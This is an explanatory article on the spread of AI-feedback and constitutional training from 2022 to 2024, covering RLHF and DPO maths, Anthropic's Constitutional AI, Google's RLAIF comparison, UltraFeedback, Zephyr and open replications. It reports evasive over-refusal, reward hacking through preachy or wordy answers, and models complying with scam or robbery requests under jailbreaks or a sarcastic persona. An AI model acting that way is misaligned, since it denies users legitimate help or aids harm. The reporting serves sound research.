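# The spread of AI-feedback and constitutional training, 2023 to 2024

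## How does training on AI feedback work, and what had Anthropic shown by 2022?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using another model's judgements of its answers. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people make those judgements. The AI company Anthropic introduced the term in December 2022 as part of a method it called Constitutional AI, in which the judging model assesses answers against a short list of written principles. Over the next two years, other laboratories and open-model developers adopted versions of it. People still disagree about whether AI judges help humans oversee systems too capable to check by hand, or whether a judge's mistakes carry over into the next model and multiply.

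### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

During pretraining, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This makes the model fluent, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to do what users ask, using three steps that became the standard method.

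The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. The second step is to train a reward model. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and trained the reward model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the labels were quite noisy. The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy (the model being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its scores, with no further human labeling. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than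 a hundred times larger.

A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model connects the pairs to the scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the labels people gave as probable as possible.

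The reinforcement learning step then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The left-hand term is the average reward. The other term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's responses have moved from that model's, and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from a limited set of responses, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. A policy trained only to maximize the score can end up giving answers that score highly but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) list repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers as the typical symptoms.

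Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) in *Direct Preference Optimization*, pursues the same objective in fewer steps. It starts from the known exact solution, in which the best policy's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled. Rearranging this solution shows that a policy's probabilities, compared with the starting model's, imply a reward for each response, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences between scores. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on the preference pairs as a classification problem, with no separate reward model and no need to generate new answers during training.

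This mathematics is the same whether a human or an AI compared the pair. Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF in statistical terms as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI does. The later steps can stay unchanged, and they will fit the AI judge's biases as closely as its good judgements.

### The problem with Anthropic's human labels

Anthropic had used RLHF itself earlier in 2022 and had run into trouble with harmful requests. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers produced two separate sets of comparisons. In one, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* answer, so that the researchers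 could explore how the model failed.

"I can't answer that" scores very well on such data. The policy learned from the labels what to avoid, but very little about what a good reply to a bad request looks like. At one stage, many of the policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Constitutional AI was largely an attempt to get rid of these evasions, and it was also an early trial of using AI systems to help supervise other AI systems.

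### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) announced the method on 15 December. It has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage. The paper illustrates the supervised stage with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The starting model has been trained with RLHF only for helpfulness, so it complies and names an app, which the researchers invented. The researchers then give the same model a pre-written instruction to identify ways in which its last response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes a critique, saying that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. It is then told to rewrite the response without the harmful content, and its new answer advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The original question and the revised answer together become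 a training example.

Each critique instruction and its matching revision instruction together count as one principle. There were 16 principles, many of them near-duplicates, and the researchers have said they chose them in an ad hoc way. The procedure ran four times on each prompt, using a randomly drawn principle each time. The random draw can produce odd results. In one example, about stealing from a grocery store, the model wrote in its second critique that the answer was perfect. The fourth critique was based on a principle about young children, and in it the model objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for them.

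The researchers ran this on 182,831 red-team prompts. People had written 42,496 of them, and a model had generated the other 140,335. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. To keep the new model useful, they also trained it on the helpful model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

The critiques seem to have mattered less than the description suggests. Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision nearly always removed most of the harm. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The researchers kept the critiques partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. Adding principles did not raise the harmlessness scores, although the researchers thought it made the revisions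 more varied.

### AI comparisons and a hybrid reward model

In the reinforcement learning stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. A judge, which in the basic version is a pretrained language model, receives the conversation, the answers marked A and B, and a principle drawn from a second list of 16. One principle is to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another is to choose the one that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as the label, so a label might be 70/30 rather than a simple choice of A or B.

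Before training anything, the researchers tested how well models could judge answers, using 438 pairs that Anthropic staff had written and ranked. Large models did much better when they reasoned step by step before choosing. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters, the largest size in the study, would perform about as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This was an extrapolation, and the models were scored against the judgments of the people designing the method.

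The judge made one harmlessness comparison per prompt, 182,831 in all. The researchers combined these with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single reward model (Anthropic calls it a preference model) on both sets, so over 40% of its training comparisons came from people. People also supplied the worked examples in the judge's prompt and the labels used to train the helpful model at the start of the pipeline. The claim to have used no human labels is therefore true only of harmlessness. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF, with the same settings as in Anthropic's earlier work.

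### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers tested the models in open-ended conversations, choosing the better of two models' answers at each turn. The researchers converted their 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human feedback alone. The supervised stage was not enough by itself, since the model it produced was both more harmful and less helpful than the one trained with human labels for both qualities.

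For this test, Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The rival model had learned from older labels, collected without that instruction, which had probably rewarded evasion. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model's harmlessness score fell later in training because the crowdworkers were marking it down for the evasiveness it had learned.

Still, the human-feedback model's evasiveness was a real defect. When asked about the best career path for a woman, it said it was unable to respond, while the constitutional model gave a rather bland answer. Constitutional AI deserves credit for fixing a problem that users would have noticed, but it is much harder to say how much of its lead in harmlessness would remain under the old instructions.

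### Over-training and its remedies

With too much training, the new models became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added boilerplate comfort to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One policy, asked whether white people are superior to other races, firmly rejected the idea and then assured the questioner that they were worthy exactly as they were. This is reward hacking. It resembles the compulsive therapy advice that Bai and colleagues had seen with human labels in April, so AI judges are not the only cause. The drift penalty was probably too weak to help in either case. In the April work, $\beta$ was 0.001 and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically reduced the reward by less than 0.1.

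The researchers tried several remedies. They reworded some principles to steer the judge away from preachy or over-reactive answers, and they spread the labelling over all 16 principles instead of relying on one. They also kept the judge's probabilities as soft labels, which worked much better than rounding each to 0 or 1.

In a second version of the method, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, which made soft labels harder to get. It had usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. The researchers clamped them, first to between 20% and 80%, which helped slightly, and then to between 40% and 60%, which helped more. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why this might work. A label of 98% pushes the reward model towards a gap of almost four points between two answers' scores, while a label of 60% pushes it towards a gap of only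 0.4, so the policy has much less to gain from an extreme answer. The evidence for most of these fixes is the researchers' impression of the outputs, not measurements of how much each one contributed.

### Two ideas under one name

Constitutional AI combined two ideas that can be used separately. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about this kind of training, complained in a 2023 Interconnects newsletter post, *Beyond human data*, that Anthropic had introduced two terms at once and people had come to treat them as synonyms.

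RLAIF is the more general idea. It needs a judge and some instruction about what to compare, but no constitution. The instruction can be as plain as asking which of two summaries is better, as Google's researchers later did. Written principles can also be used without reinforcement learning. The critique-and-revision stage is ordinary fine-tuning on text that a model has rewritten. Bai and colleagues, who were worried about misuse, pointed out that this made it accessible to people without the machinery for reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles it had published in 2023 with a long document setting out what its model Claude is and what values it should embody (Fortune, 2026).

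### The missing comparison

These results don't settle whether AI labels are as good as human ones, because Anthropic's AI-feedback and human-feedback models differed in other ways besides who judged harmlessness. The AI-feedback model began reinforcement learning already fine-tuned on revised answers, while the human-feedback model began as a raw pretrained model. The human harmlessness labels were also collected earlier than the final evaluations, under different instructions and from a different supplier's workers. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

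The gap matters because human and AI labels tend to have different kinds of error. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes human preference data as noisy but low in bias, and AI data as the reverse. Noise largely averages out over a hundred thousand comparisons, but a consistent bias remains, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards it. A fair test would give human and AI labellers the same pairs of answers, train from the same starting model and change nothing else. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) set out to run such a test at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and noted that Anthropic's paper "did not directly compare" human and AI feedback.

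## Did AI labels match human labels in Google's comparison?

Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared, had a language model compare the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. Human raters liked the two policies about equally for summarizing and helpful conversation, and they judged the policy trained on AI labels harmless more often. The first version of the paper, in September 2023, covered only summaries. The conversation tasks and the experiments with smaller language models as judges came later, and the final version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024.

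### The set-up

The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose Google model. The policies and reward models all started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the study. The data came from OpenAI, which had people compare 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and from Anthropic, which had collected over 40,000 comparisons for helpfulness and over 40,000 for harmlessness.

Google's comparison is much closer to a fair test than Anthropic's, but the AI-label and human-label arms were not completely separate. The researchers chose the AI judge's prompts by checking its answers against 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task, so human labels shaped the AI arm. An AI model also helped pick the final version of each policy, including the one trained on human labels.

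### How the judge made a label

In the prompt for summaries, the researchers defined a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They gave the judge a post and two summaries and asked it to explain which was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt and asked for the preferred summary, "1" or "2". For the label, they used the probabilities of those two answers, rescaled to add up to 100%.

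Suppose the researchers show the judge a pair of summaries with A first, and it gives "1" a probability of 63% and "2" a probability of 27%, with the rest on other words. Rescaling these two probabilities to total 100% gives A 70%. When the researchers reverse the order, A gets 55%. The final label is the average, 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, training on that label pushes the reward model to score A about half a point higher than B.

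The second pass is there because the order of the summaries can affect a judge's choice. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both passes for 18% of pairs, even though the summaries had swapped places. Extra-Small did so for 56%, nearly always choosing the summary shown second.

Averaging copes with this surprisingly well. Suppose that quality adds $q$ to the log-odds of A winning, and that being shown first adds $b$. The averaged label for A is then

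$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(q+b)+\sigma(q-b)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which is above 50% exactly when $q$ is positive. However large $b$ is, it can't make the worse summary win. It only drags the label towards 50/50. With $q=0.5$ and $b=2$, for example, A gets 55% instead of the 62% it would get from an unbiased judge. Real order bias won't be this regular, but to a first approximation it makes labels weaker rather than wrong.

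Some newer judges still favor an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the win rate of the answer in one position differed from 50% in 21 judge models. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than 5 for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, and 19 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Small models vary a lot. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found almost no preference for either position in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong preference for the second summary in Claude Haiku 4.5. Researchers still use the same remedy of querying judges in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this after finding that three small judges contradicted themselves on 25% to 76% of pairs.

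### What the raters preferred

Three raters ranked each set of the policies' answers to new prompts. For harmlessness, they instead marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. The policies trained with reinforcement learning wrote longer summaries than the SFT model, about 160 characters compared with 132, and people tend to favour longer text. Lee and colleagues therefore modelled how relative length affected the raters' choices and used this to estimate the results for answers of equal length.

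| Comparison | Raters' verdict | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
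| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: SFT | 64% | 64% |

On summaries, adjusting for length removes more than half of each method's lead over supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It barely changes the comparison between human and AI labels, because both policies' summaries had become longer by about the same amount.

The harmlessness result favours AI labels, but it is the least trustworthy result in the comparison. The reward model trained on AI labels agreed with held-out human judgements of harmlessness less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7% against 72.1%), yet Google's raters judged its policy's answers harmless more often. Those raters may have been applying a different standard from the crowdworkers who labelled Anthropic's data. A policy that refuses everything would also get a perfect harmless rate, and Constitutional AI was meant to fix that failing.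 There is some reason to worry about this, because when *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained policies on Anthropic's harmlessness data using AI judgements made during training, the answers shrank to between about 30 and 50 characters, which leaves room for little more than a refusal.

### Smaller judges and direct scores

PaLM 2 Large was far bigger than the policy it was used to train, so the main result could just be distillation from a strong model to a weak one. To check, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) policy 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% with the large judge.

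They also tried removing the reward model altogether. In direct RLAIF, the judge reads each answer as the policy produces it and rates it from 1 to 10. The researchers don't take the single most likely rating. They take the average of all ten, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the score is 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1. The researchers then rescale the scores to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, the reward for this answer is about 0.36. Using a large judge takes a lot of computation because it has to score every new answer throughout training, so they used Extra-Small here as well.

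Raters preferred direct RLAIF to SFT 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpfulness. On summaries they also preferred it to the version that used the same small judge to train a reward model, by 60% to 40%, or 56% to 44% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the judge's information is lost when a reward model learns from its labels. The form of the question may also matter, since the ten judge models that He and colleagues tested agreed with people more often when they scored answers one at a time than when they compared pairs. Some of that gap is probably due to order bias, because He and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the two orders, whereas Google merged the two sets of probabilities into one label.

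Only the 66% result, for helpfulness, counts as strict self-improvement, because the judge and the starting policy were the same instruction-tuned model. For summaries, the policy had first been trained further on Reddit posts, so it was a different model from its judge, though the same size.

### Why a weak judge was good enough

PaLM 2 Extra-Small's success as a judge is odd because its labels for summaries matched the human label only 62.7% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. PaLM 2 Small agreed with the human label 73.8% of the time and PaLM 2 Large 78.0%. Lee and colleagues compared the top figure with an estimate that people agree with one another on 73% to 77% of such pairs. This comparison somewhat overstates the judge's performance, since they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. The best prompts reached 69.1% agreement on helpfulness and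 72.1% on harmlessness.

This is probably in large part because the small judge's errors were weak. If it was right half the time on the 56% of pairs where it chose the same position in both orders, it must have been right on about 79% of the rest to reach 62.7% overall. Averaging the two orders would have left many of the bad labels near 50/50, where they have little influence on the reward model. Training can also smooth out random mistakes. The reward model trained on these labels agreed with people 66.4% of the time, slightly more often than the labels did, although on a different set of pairs.

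Later experiments with even smaller judges fit this explanation. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained a judge of only 125 million parameters on a portion of Anthropic's human labels and had it label the remaining pairs. Policies trained on its labels matched or beat policies trained on the human labels for the same pairs. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, found that keeping only the 30% of labels a small judge was most confident about worked even better. In both studies the judge, unlike Google's, had learned the task from human labels, and a reward model rather than people did most or all of the scoring.

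Judge quality still matters somewhat. Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels that PaLM 2 Large produced with different prompts. One set of labels agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%, and raters preferred the policy trained on the second set 59% of the time. It is hard to see why two points of agreement would matter that much when the fifteen-point gap between Large and Extra-Small made little visible difference. Surprisingly, the worse policy's reward model agreed with people more often, 77.9% of the time against 74.2%. Agreement with human labels seems to be a rough guide at best to how good the trained policy will be.

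### How far the parity goes

The ties in the table mean that the raters' choices showed no significant difference, which doesn't establish that the methods are equal. The measurements were fairly noisy. After the length adjustment, RLHF beat SFT on summaries by 61% in one of the paper's experiments and by 67% in another, so a real difference of a few points between human and AI labels could easily have gone unnoticed.

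The range of tasks was also narrow. The study mainly covered summarizing Reddit posts and answering everyday requests, which a large model already does well and raters can check by reading. Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but once they had corrected for length, neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement over SFT. The study did not test whether an AI judge can assess work that people would struggle to check, which AI feedback would have to do to help oversee more capable systems.

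Combining human and AI labels did not help either. A policy trained on both beat SFT 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Pooling the labels may have been a poor way to combine them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports better results from having people check and correct AI labels. On the more objective judgements, agreement was 75% for AI alone, 81% for people without AI tools and 87% for AI labels that people had curated.

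The strongest argument for AI labels was their lower cost. Lee and colleagues estimated that each one cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's 2023 rates. They assumed that the model would judge each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, using 830 tokens (pieces of words) of prompt and 61 of explanation each time. Google Cloud's human labelling service charged about $0.11 per 50 words, or $0.67 for a post and two summaries, so the AI label was over ten times cheaper. At those rates, labelling all 92,000 summary pairs would cost around $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI judge.

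In the newest direct comparison, *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal amounts on human and synthetic preference data and trained several families of models on each. Synthetic data won easily, as the cheaper source should on a fixed budget if a label from either is worth about the same. It achieved high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and did not catch up on summaries at any budget tested. They also found that one widely used source of human preferences was substantially worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted the subject matter. Whether AI labels match human labels therefore depends a good deal on which human labels are used.

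Lee and colleagues warned that a judge's biases could pass into its labels and that reinforcement learning could then amplify them. For medicine, law and employment, they recommended treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard. An agreement rate is not much help in detecting such biases. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the probability that the AI prefers an answer and the probability that people do. If people split 70/30 on every pair, a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with 70% of individual human labels. If it instead always sided with the minority on one subject that made up a tenth of the pairs, it would still agree with 66%.

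## How did open models and other labs adopt the methods, and what did AI feedback add?

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were slow to try AI feedback. In his 2023 Interconnects post, Lambert attributed this partly to its reputation for being complicated. It was also easier to have GPT-4 write instructions and answers and then fine-tune a small model on them. Having GPT-4 judge answers on a large scale was expensive because OpenAI charged for every call, although Lambert thought a few thousand prompts would probably be enough to get started. The developers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, already used GPT-4 to grade its answers, but only to evaluate the finished model.

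Lambert guessed that AI feedback would be the next phase for open models, and within months it was. He was on one of the teams that brought this about at Hugging Face, which hosts and develops open models.

### GPT-4 as the judge

The labels came from a group based mainly at Tsinghua University. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, picked at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. It included several sizes of the same model family so that a reward model couldn't learn to treat one family's style as the sign of a good answer.

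GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It had a written description of what each score meant and gave reasons for its scores. This produced about 340,000 comparisons, nearly four times as many as in the summary data Google used. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so it would have graded one of its own answers on roughly a quarter of the prompts.

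To see whether people agreed with GPT-4, the researchers had three students compare 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, since ties were allowed. By this measure, GPT-4 seemed about as good a judge as another student, but its results differed more from the human ones on individual benchmarks than on average. Across three benchmarks, GPT-4 gave the model that Cui and colleagues had trained an average win rate of 67%, and the human majority gave it 64%. GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than the human one on one benchmark and 15 points higher on another.

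The labels were still useful. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-labelled datasets. Adding human data to its training raised this to 71.0%. Reinforcement learning with the reward model trained on both kinds of data raised a 13-billion-parameter chat model's average win rate from 53% to 70%, as judged by GPT-4.

Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward also worked well. Cui and colleagues tried this on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate rose from 77% to 92%, while the model trained with reinforcement learning reached 86%. However, this method takes 16 times as much computation to generate each reply.

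### Zephyr

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4's scores in a training recipe that a small team could run in a few hours. They started from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 conversations selected from 1.47 million generated by GPT-3.5. They reduced the dataset partly because an early version of the model would preface its answers with "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

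They then built one preference pair from each UltraFeedback prompt. The preferred answer was the one with the highest average score from GPT-4, and they drew the rejected answer at random from the other three. Always choosing the worst answer would have made the pairs easier and less varied. Finally, they trained the model on these pairs with DPO. Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

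Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives answers to two-part questions a mark out of 10. Llama 2 Chat 70B, a Meta model ten times the size and trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-3.5 scored higher than both, at 7.94, and Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models at maths and coding.

Tunstall and colleagues also tried leaving out or replacing parts of the recipe:

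| Training given to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-ranked UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Released model: SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

They describe the gain from DPO as large on both tests, but the AlpacaEval figure hardly changed after one pass and clearly improved only after three. The middle row shows that imitating the best-rated answers made the model worse. Learning to tell those answers from the others made it better, which suggests that the comparisons contained information that the answers alone did not.

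In this work, GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the resulting models. Tunstall and colleagues name its use as a grader as their main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and wordy answers that may be wrong. They also took no steps to make Zephyr safe. When they asked it for a scam text message, it wrote one and added a disclaimer about educational purposes. Cui and colleagues also did not set out to include safety conversations in their data. Open developers first used AI feedback to make models more helpful, whereas Anthropic had developed it to make a model harmless.

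### Imitating the judge instead

Zephyr's developers trained it on answers from GPT-3.5 and preference judgments from GPT-4, a much stronger model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the gap between these two models explained most of the benefit of AI feedback in open models. The team, from Stanford University and Toyota Research Institute, included three co-inventors of DPO.

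They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had had with ChatGPT, and trained a range of open pretrained models in three ways:

- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts;
- imitating GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on the other 90% with GPT-4 as judge;
- imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

Ten percent of the imitation data was enough, because adding more barely helped. Each DPO pair contained one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the policy, which had worked better than pairing two of the policy's own answers. GPT-4 then evaluated the finished models on AlpacaEval with the same prompt it had used to produce the training labels. These choices should all have favoured the models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

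AI feedback beat imitating GPT-3.5, in some cases by more than 10 points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But just imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the whole feedback pipeline for every model tested. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

For the conference version, Sharma and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a separate reward model on Mistral 7B. It added at most 3.4 points to the win rate, compared with 14.4 for DPO. They thought their limited computing budget might explain the small gain, so the result is weak evidence of how reinforcement learning performs at full scale.

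GPT-4 was grading models that had learned to write like GPT-4, and the Claude experiment had the same problem, so some of the advantage of imitation may be a matter of style. I would have more confidence in the result if people had done the scoring.

### Why feedback might add so little

What a model gained from feedback seemed to depend mostly on the model itself. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B to test whether Llama's own answers were too poor to learn from. Llama had a win rate of 45.0% when it trained on pairs containing its own answers and 47.6% on pairs containing Mistral's. Mistral reached 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's. Both differences are only slightly larger than the standard error, while the gap between the two models is over 20 points.

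They also built a toy bandit problem with 100 possible actions ranked from worst to best. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions, and the other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's actions, labelled without bias using the true reward. The best policy that feedback can produce comes from the exact solution behind DPO, which multiplies each action's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, here with $\beta = 0.1$. A learned reward 0.5 higher than another action's therefore multiplies the relative odds by $e^5$, or about 148. But if the student started out a million times less likely to choose the better action, it will still almost never choose it. The reward model has also seen hardly any examples of such actions, so its scores for them are unreliable. In the simulation, feedback improved the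 student, but imitating the teacher earned more reward.

The toy problem shows that even perfect labels can't reinforce good answers that the policy never produces. It doesn't fully explain the main experiments, in which one answer in each pair came from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, the pairs contained strong answers, but feedback still added almost nothing.

Sharma and colleagues did not conclude that RLHF is unnecessary, because people writing example answers at scale often produce mediocre ones, yet prefer longer, more detailed answers when they compare. They thought AI feedback could still work well with good labels and enough strong answers to compare. They also thought it might be a cheap way to train for safety, but they did not test that use.

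### Developers with no stronger model to imitate

A small team with access to GPT-4 should probably try buying answers from it before buying judgements. Answers may also be cheaper, since a judge has to read the prompt and two answers to produce one label.

A company whose own model is the best available can have it write new examples, but has no better model to copy. AI feedback can still help if the judge can identify answers that are better than the policy's usual ones. Sharma and colleagues doubted that this is easy, because language models are often better at writing answers than at judging them. In Google's experiment, however, AI feedback improved the policy even when the judge was no bigger than the policy. I read the Stanford and Toyota result mainly as a finding about distillation, which was how most open developers were using AI feedback in 2023.

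### Written principles in a small open model

UltraFeedback scored responses against written standards, but open developers had done little with the critique-and-revision half of Constitutional AI. In February 2024, Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* gave a full recipe for it.

The team generated the data with Mistral 7B Instruct, which follows instructions well and has few guardrails. They gave it red-team prompts that Anthropic had released, such as how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. The model answered, criticized its answer under one of Anthropic's published principles and then rewrote it. The rewrites tended to open with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", so the team added worked examples to the principles.

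Hugging Face's researchers split about 42,600 prompts in half. They used one half for SFT data, pairing each prompt with its revised answer, and the other for preference pairs, with the revision preferred over the original. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B on a mixture of the revisions and the GPT-3.5 conversations used for Zephyr, and finished with DPO. Hugging Face's model card, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, also lists UltraFeedback among the DPO data, so the final model was also trained on GPT-4's judgements.

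The recipe always treated the revision as the better answer, whereas Anthropic's second stage used a judge to compare answers. The team saw that the model sometimes failed to notice what was wrong with its first answer, and in those cases the label could be meaningless.

The results were still promising. Adding 15% of the constitutional data to the SFT mixture raised the MT-Bench score from about 6.25 to 6.38, so the safety training had no obvious cost in helpfulness. The team then tried ten harmful prompts, with and without a jailbreak (a message designed to talk the model out of its restrictions):

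| Model | Safe answers, plain prompt | Safe answers, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional data, SFT and DPO | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constitutional data, SFT only | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| No constitutional data, SFT and DPO | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Ten prompts are far too few to measure safety precisely, but all the improvement in these scores came from the SFT stage, and the preference stage added nothing.

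Hugging Face also rewrote two principles to make the refusals sarcastic, like those of xAI's chatbot Grok. The tone changed as intended, but in one generated example the model mocked a user who asked about the best time to rob a convenience store, then answered the question instead of refusing. It recommended going at night, when fewer people would be around.

Replications in 2025 gave mixed results for small models that critique themselves. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B and cut the success rate of harmful prompts by 40.8%. But helpfulness scores fell by 9.8%, and the final model showed signs of collapse, which can happen when a model trains on its own flawed output. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Menke and Tan, 2025) tested self-critique in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whose refusals had been removed. The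 Llama-based models gave substantially less harmful answers, while Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 improved less.

### What other laboratories disclosed

By late 2024, several companies had described using parts of Constitutional AI. Some observers were nevertheless still asking why no company except Anthropic seemed to use it, when it appeared to work about as well as RLHF and needed less human labour.

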